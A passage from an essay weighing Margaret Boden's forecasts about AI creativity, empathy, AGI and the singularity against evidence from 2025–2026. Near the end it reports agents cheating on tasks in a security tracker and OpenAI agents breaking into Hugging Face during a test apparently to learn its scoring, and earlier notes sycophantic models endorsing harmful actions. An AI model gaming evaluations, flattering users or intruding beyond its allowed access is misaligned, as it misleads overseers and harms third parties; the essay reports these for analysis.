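Mathematics and computer science avoid much of this difficulty, because a proof can show that an idea works. On November 23, 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The weight could be the length of cable needed to join a group of villages to one electricity supply. An algorithm runs in linear time if the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network, which is about as fast as possible, since reading the list of links takes that long.

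Researchers already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices, and a method without random choices whose running time exceeded linear by a factor that stays tiny for any network anyone could build. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing costs, but they could not say how fast that was. Finding a linear-time method without random choices had been a major open problem for decades, according to Aaronson, who reported the result in the same post as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

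The algorithm is historically creative in Boden's sense, because nobody had found such an algorithm before. It best fits her exploratory type, because the problem, the permitted operations and the definition of success were all set before the model began, and the model found something within those limits that people had missed. To call it transformational, one would have to show that the model dropped an assumption that earlier researchers had relied on, and solving an old problem does not by itself show that. People also judged the algorithm's value. They had decided long before that such an algorithm would matter, and the three authors checked that this one was correct.

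Boden also imagined a harder test, in which a program would persuade people to value ideas that had at first perplexed or even repelled them. She called this "the ultimate vindication" of AI creativity and thought it a very long way off. AI has at least produced ideas that perplex people. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks struggling to understand the proof, according to her husband, Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). She studied it with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and by late October she was lecturing on it. The model helped people understand a machine's unfamiliar argument, but every specialist already wanted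 a proof, so nobody had to be persuaded of its value. A machine that won people over to a new kind of music, or to a question they had thought pointless, would come closer to meeting Boden's test.

### Sympathetic replies

Boden thought that programs designed to offer companionship and comfort were unlikely to produce "subtly appropriate" text (p. 74). In 2017 she went further, writing that AI would never match an appropriate human response to emotion.

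Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht tested something close to this in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). In four experiments, 556 people read accounts of personal experiences along with replies from GPT-4 and from humans. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line responders and even when they knew which replies were from AI. The 2017 forecast failed within eight years, at least for single written replies. The raters were reading about other people's troubles, so the experiments don't show how a reply feels to the person who needs it, or how well a program would follow someone's grief over months.

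People can also rate a response highly because it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including in cases involving deception or harm. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated that advice more highly. A "subtly appropriate" response would surely sometimes be unwelcome, as a good friend's is. Boden's narrower remark on p. 74 has held up better than her "never".

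A Turing test measures whether people can tell a program from a person in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one with 284 participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a particular character, 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Five minutes of chat is far from the "rich and subtle" conversation that Boden called a fantasy in 2018, and the judges were trying to identify the machine rather than discussing anything they cared about. Still, the result shows that people can no longer rely on the quality of short messages to tell whether a person or a program wrote them.

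### Companions and dignity

The effects of prolonged use are less clear than the ratings. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether having one did harm overall.

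In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave some of 210 adults with mental health symptoms four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the others on a waiting list for comparison. On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it. Staff supervised the conversations, unlike on most companion apps, and a waiting list is a weak comparison.

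Boden's other objection does not depend on trial results. She warned that computer companions betray the dignity of the people who use them (pp. 161–162), because users confide in something that feels no concern and whose sympathy is meaningless. Better wording would not make the concern real, and may make its absence easier to overlook. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, provides some evidence that this matters to people. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, the researchers showed people replies written by AI but attributed some of them to a human. People found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written it, and some preferred to wait for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from AI.

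An adult who knows what the program is and finds it useful could reasonably reply that her dignity is her own business. She may have nobody else to talk to at three in the morning, and people have long confided in diaries, which feel no concern either, although a diary does not answer as if it cared. The objection about dignity is strongest for the users Boden was writing about in 2017, elderly people in need of company, because someone with dementia may be unable to remember that the sympathetic voice belongs to a machine.

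## Evidence from the field on general intelligence and the singularity

Boden's case against the singularity (pp. 153–158) rests on practical obstacles. She accepted that AGI is possible in principle, because she thought of the mind as a virtual machine, meaning the information-processing system that a brain runs, and computers run virtual machines too. Faster chips and more data make a program run better, she argued, but researchers would still have to work out what the program should be. For that they would need a theory of how the human mind works, and psychologists were nowhere near having one. The search would also be very expensive, and she did not expect anyone to pay for it. Since superhuman AI would require AGI first, she saw no prospect of a singularity.

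The argument is only as strong as its premises, and ten years of events bear on most of them.

### Computing power without a theory

An experiment from 2020 bears directly on her claim about computing power. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight versions of one type of network, which differed mainly in size, and gave them arithmetic problems after a few worked examples. Nobody had programmed a method of addition into any of them. The version with 13 billion adjustable connections got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and the version with 175 billion got nearly all of them right.

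In Boden's terms, training had found a virtual machine that the engineers had not written, and the larger network could hold a better one. She was right that hardware and program are different. But a computer can also search for the program, and more computing power and data improve the search.

Besides computing power, LLMs needed the transformer and training by rewards. Neither is a theory of psychology, let alone the complete one that Boden said human-level AI would require. Machines that prove theorems and write convincing fiction without any such theory are strong evidence against that requirement, even though they are not AGI.

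### Copying a brain

Some believers in the singularity hoped that whole-brain emulation, scanning a brain and reproducing it in software neuron by neuron, would make a theory of intelligence unnecessary. Boden doubted that such a copy would explain intelligence, because a list of connections does not reveal what the brain is computing.

Work on small animals supports Boden's skepticism. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and forty years later they still cannot derive all of the worm's behaviour from it. The diagram omits the strength of each connection, among other things. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the 139,255 neurons of an adult fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a simple simulation from the map, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved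 in feeding and grooming. But feeding and grooming are among the simpler things a fly does, and a human brain has some 86 billion neurons.

Explaining intelligence is different from producing it, however. If a copied human brain worked, it would be a human-level machine that nobody understood, and Boden's claim that such a machine requires a complete theory would be false. Her doubt about emulation is a good point about science, but it is weak evidence that AGI is far off. Progress instead came from networks that only loosely resemble brains, and their makers do not fully understand them either.

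### Funding

Boden told Oxford University Press in 2016 that human-level AI was too difficult and too expensive. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and some unrelated items, so it is not a budget for AGI, though one percent of it would still be more than $30 billion.

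Her expectation was reasonable in 2016, when a company could earn money from a program that did one job well but had no obvious way to profit from research into general intelligence. With LLMs, companies no longer have to choose between the two, because customers pay for the same model to write code, translate contracts and answer letters, and a more general model is easier to sell. This premise failed more clearly than her others, though the failure would have mattered little if she had been right about the theory, since even three trillion dollars could not buy a theory that nobody knows how to look for.

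### How general current systems are

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure generality, it scores AI on ten abilities that psychologists test in people, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

GPT-5's results were very uneven. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven for reasoning on unfamiliar problems, four for vision, and none for storing new long-term memories. A person who could not remember anything from one day to the next would struggle in most jobs, however good she was at mathematics. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors would almost certainly score higher on reasoning, given GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games. But a higher total would not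 by itself show that the weakest abilities had caught up.

The ten abilities differ slightly from Boden's list, since Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skill and did not test motivation or emotion, both of which she counted. Of the abilities on her list, current systems are best at language. Readers often rate their creative work and sympathetic replies highly, but their vision is less reliable in a cluttered room than on a screen. Motivation is the hardest to assess. An AI agent can pursue a goal for hours, dividing it into smaller goals and recovering from setbacks, but a person normally supplies the goal, and Boden thought human motives involved needs that no computer has.

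Boden also required that the abilities work together. None of the six models that Epoch tested on its own staff's work met the employee standard on any task, and those tasks involved no physical work. AGI in Boden's sense had not arrived by December 2026. But her 2016 phrase "as far away as ever" is hard to reconcile with a score that doubled in under three years.

Some people in the industry expect AGI soon. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, estimated that it was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). He has a company to promote, but he also knows what its unreleased models can do.

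### AI that speeds up AI research

The singularity depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and researchers can now look for early signs of it inside AI companies.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, lists as a main finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, and as another that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major reason for the lab's recent gains. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good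 again?", 2026) carried the remark in its headline.

Both statements could be true. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then takes 55% as long as before, which makes it less than twice as fast. If coding was not the bottleneck, the gain is smaller still. The October document deserves more weight because Google wrote it to assess risk, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a recovery. Only months earlier, according to DeepTech, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

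The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

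That is the best evidence so far that the feedback has begun, but it is inconclusive. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica notes. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI has always improved fastest. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

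Forecasters still reacted strongly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) noted that under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration is "dramatic" if progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She concluded that the company had already crossed this threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

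Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the world's best people. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

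These forecasts are less independent than they look, because they rest mainly on METR's estimate for one company. That estimate surprised the forecasters, since even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Their methods now yield dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their forecasts had already moved a good deal that year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions are evidence of what informed people believe, but they would count against Boden only if the machines arrived.

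They do, however, expose a gap in her argument. Her claim "No AGI means no Singularity" holds only if a machine needs the full range of human abilities before it can improve itself. But AI research draws on only some of those abilities. A program that could not fold a dress or comfort a widow might still design better networks, and those networks might supply the missing abilities. AGI would still come before superhuman AI, as Boden said, but self-improvement could start before AGI and bring it sooner. Her defenders can answer that choosing which experiments matter is a problem of relevance, and that current models are weak at it. Probably the most important open question about her forecast is whether that weakness slows self-improvement or only delays its start.

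### Boden and other forecasters

Boden's best-known opponent was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions she discusses on p. 149. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. In 2016 most specialists would have thought 2029 too early, but it no longer looks eccentric.

Surveyed experts would also have found Boden too pessimistic. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues set a stricter standard, asking 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 when unaided machines would do every task better and more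 cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 10% chance within nine years and 50% within 45. The respondents also expected AI to write a passable high-school essay by about 2026, and chatbots were doing so by the end of 2022.

Both surveys therefore imply a chance of AGI between 10% and 50% by 2030 and better than even odds by 2100. Boden called AGI by 2030 "nonsense" and doubted it would arrive even by 2100. The surveys' definitions differ from hers, and doing every job does not require feelings, so her bar was higher in some respects. Even so, she was well on the skeptical side of her field.

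More recent forecasters have tended to make the same kind of error. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but even he had predicted a top score of only 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. These predictions covered test scores and revenue over a year or two, so they cannot settle a dispute about 2030 or 2100.

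A wrong forecast gets a worse Brier score the more confident the forecaster was. The score is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Boden gave no probabilities, so the figures below only illustrate what "AGI by 2030 is nonsense" might have meant, and compare it with a forecast of 50%.

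| Probability given to AGI by the end of 2030 | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| 50% | (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25 |

The skeptic scores about 0.25 better than the shrugger if she is right and about 0.65 worse if she is wrong, so saying 5% is the better bet as long as the real chance of AGI is below 27.5%. In 2017 few people would have put the chance much higher than that. In December 2026 many well-informed people do, although a forecast that was good when it was made can still turn out badly.

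### Robots that want nothing

In 2018 Boden added an argument against a robot takeover that did not depend on the limits of machine intelligence. She argued that robots would not want to take over, because nothing matters to an AI system. *Robot says* (Boden, 2018), an essay adapted from a lecture she gave in Cambridge that June, compared AI with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella who learns too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, a summary of the essay, explains that living creatures have to seek out what keeps them alive, while computers have no such needs. *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes the essay's description of computers' goals as "empty of feeling".

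Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) agreed that no computer of the time had anything like human motivation, but objected that Boden had not shown why computers could never have motives. A more practical objection is that a machine does not need motives to be dangerous. A chess program can beat a person without wanting to win, and most people who study AI risk worry about a machine that effectively pursues a badly specified goal, whether or not it feels anything.

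Boden herself warned in *AI: Its Nature and Future* that a system without a human sense of relevance might fulfil a goal in a disastrous way (p. 159), much as the program in her 1977 example might quieten a baby by hitting it. This warning is better than her reassurance that indifference makes a machine unlikely to seize power for its own sake, and the two are in tension. An indifferent machine would also be unlikely to stop when it was about to do something terrible on our behalf.

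Current agents show the problem on a small scale. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating on a test is far less serious than taking over the world, and the scenarios the company chose may not resemble ordinary use. But these programs did things their users would not have wanted, whether or not the programs wanted anything. The large differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce such behavior.

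### Jobs, weapons and security

Boden took the nearer dangers more seriously than the singularity. She expected AI to take over professional work and worried about how young people would then be trained (p. 160). One of her examples was the law. Junior lawyers learn their trade by searching for precedents, she said in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), and machines could already do most of this searching faster, more cheaply and often better than they could. She also expected new occupations to appear, as when car mechanics replaced people who worked with horses.

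The employment figures partly support Boden's view. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. This is roughly what one would expect if firms kept their experienced staff and gave beginners' work to machines. But according to Head Topics (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the decline elsewhere too.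 None of the three studies measured whether people who skip junior work ever acquire senior-level skills, which was Boden's greatest worry.

She also worried early about autonomous weapons. In 2018 she thought states might show the same restraint with military AI that the superpowers had shown with nuclear weapons, but feared that other groups, or even "crazy individuals", might not. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. Governments have been slow to agree on limits. After the November 2026 summit, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released afterwards.

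Boden's concern about cyber security has held up well. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks used familiar methods but were faster and cheaper, and the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human attacker involved. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test was scored.
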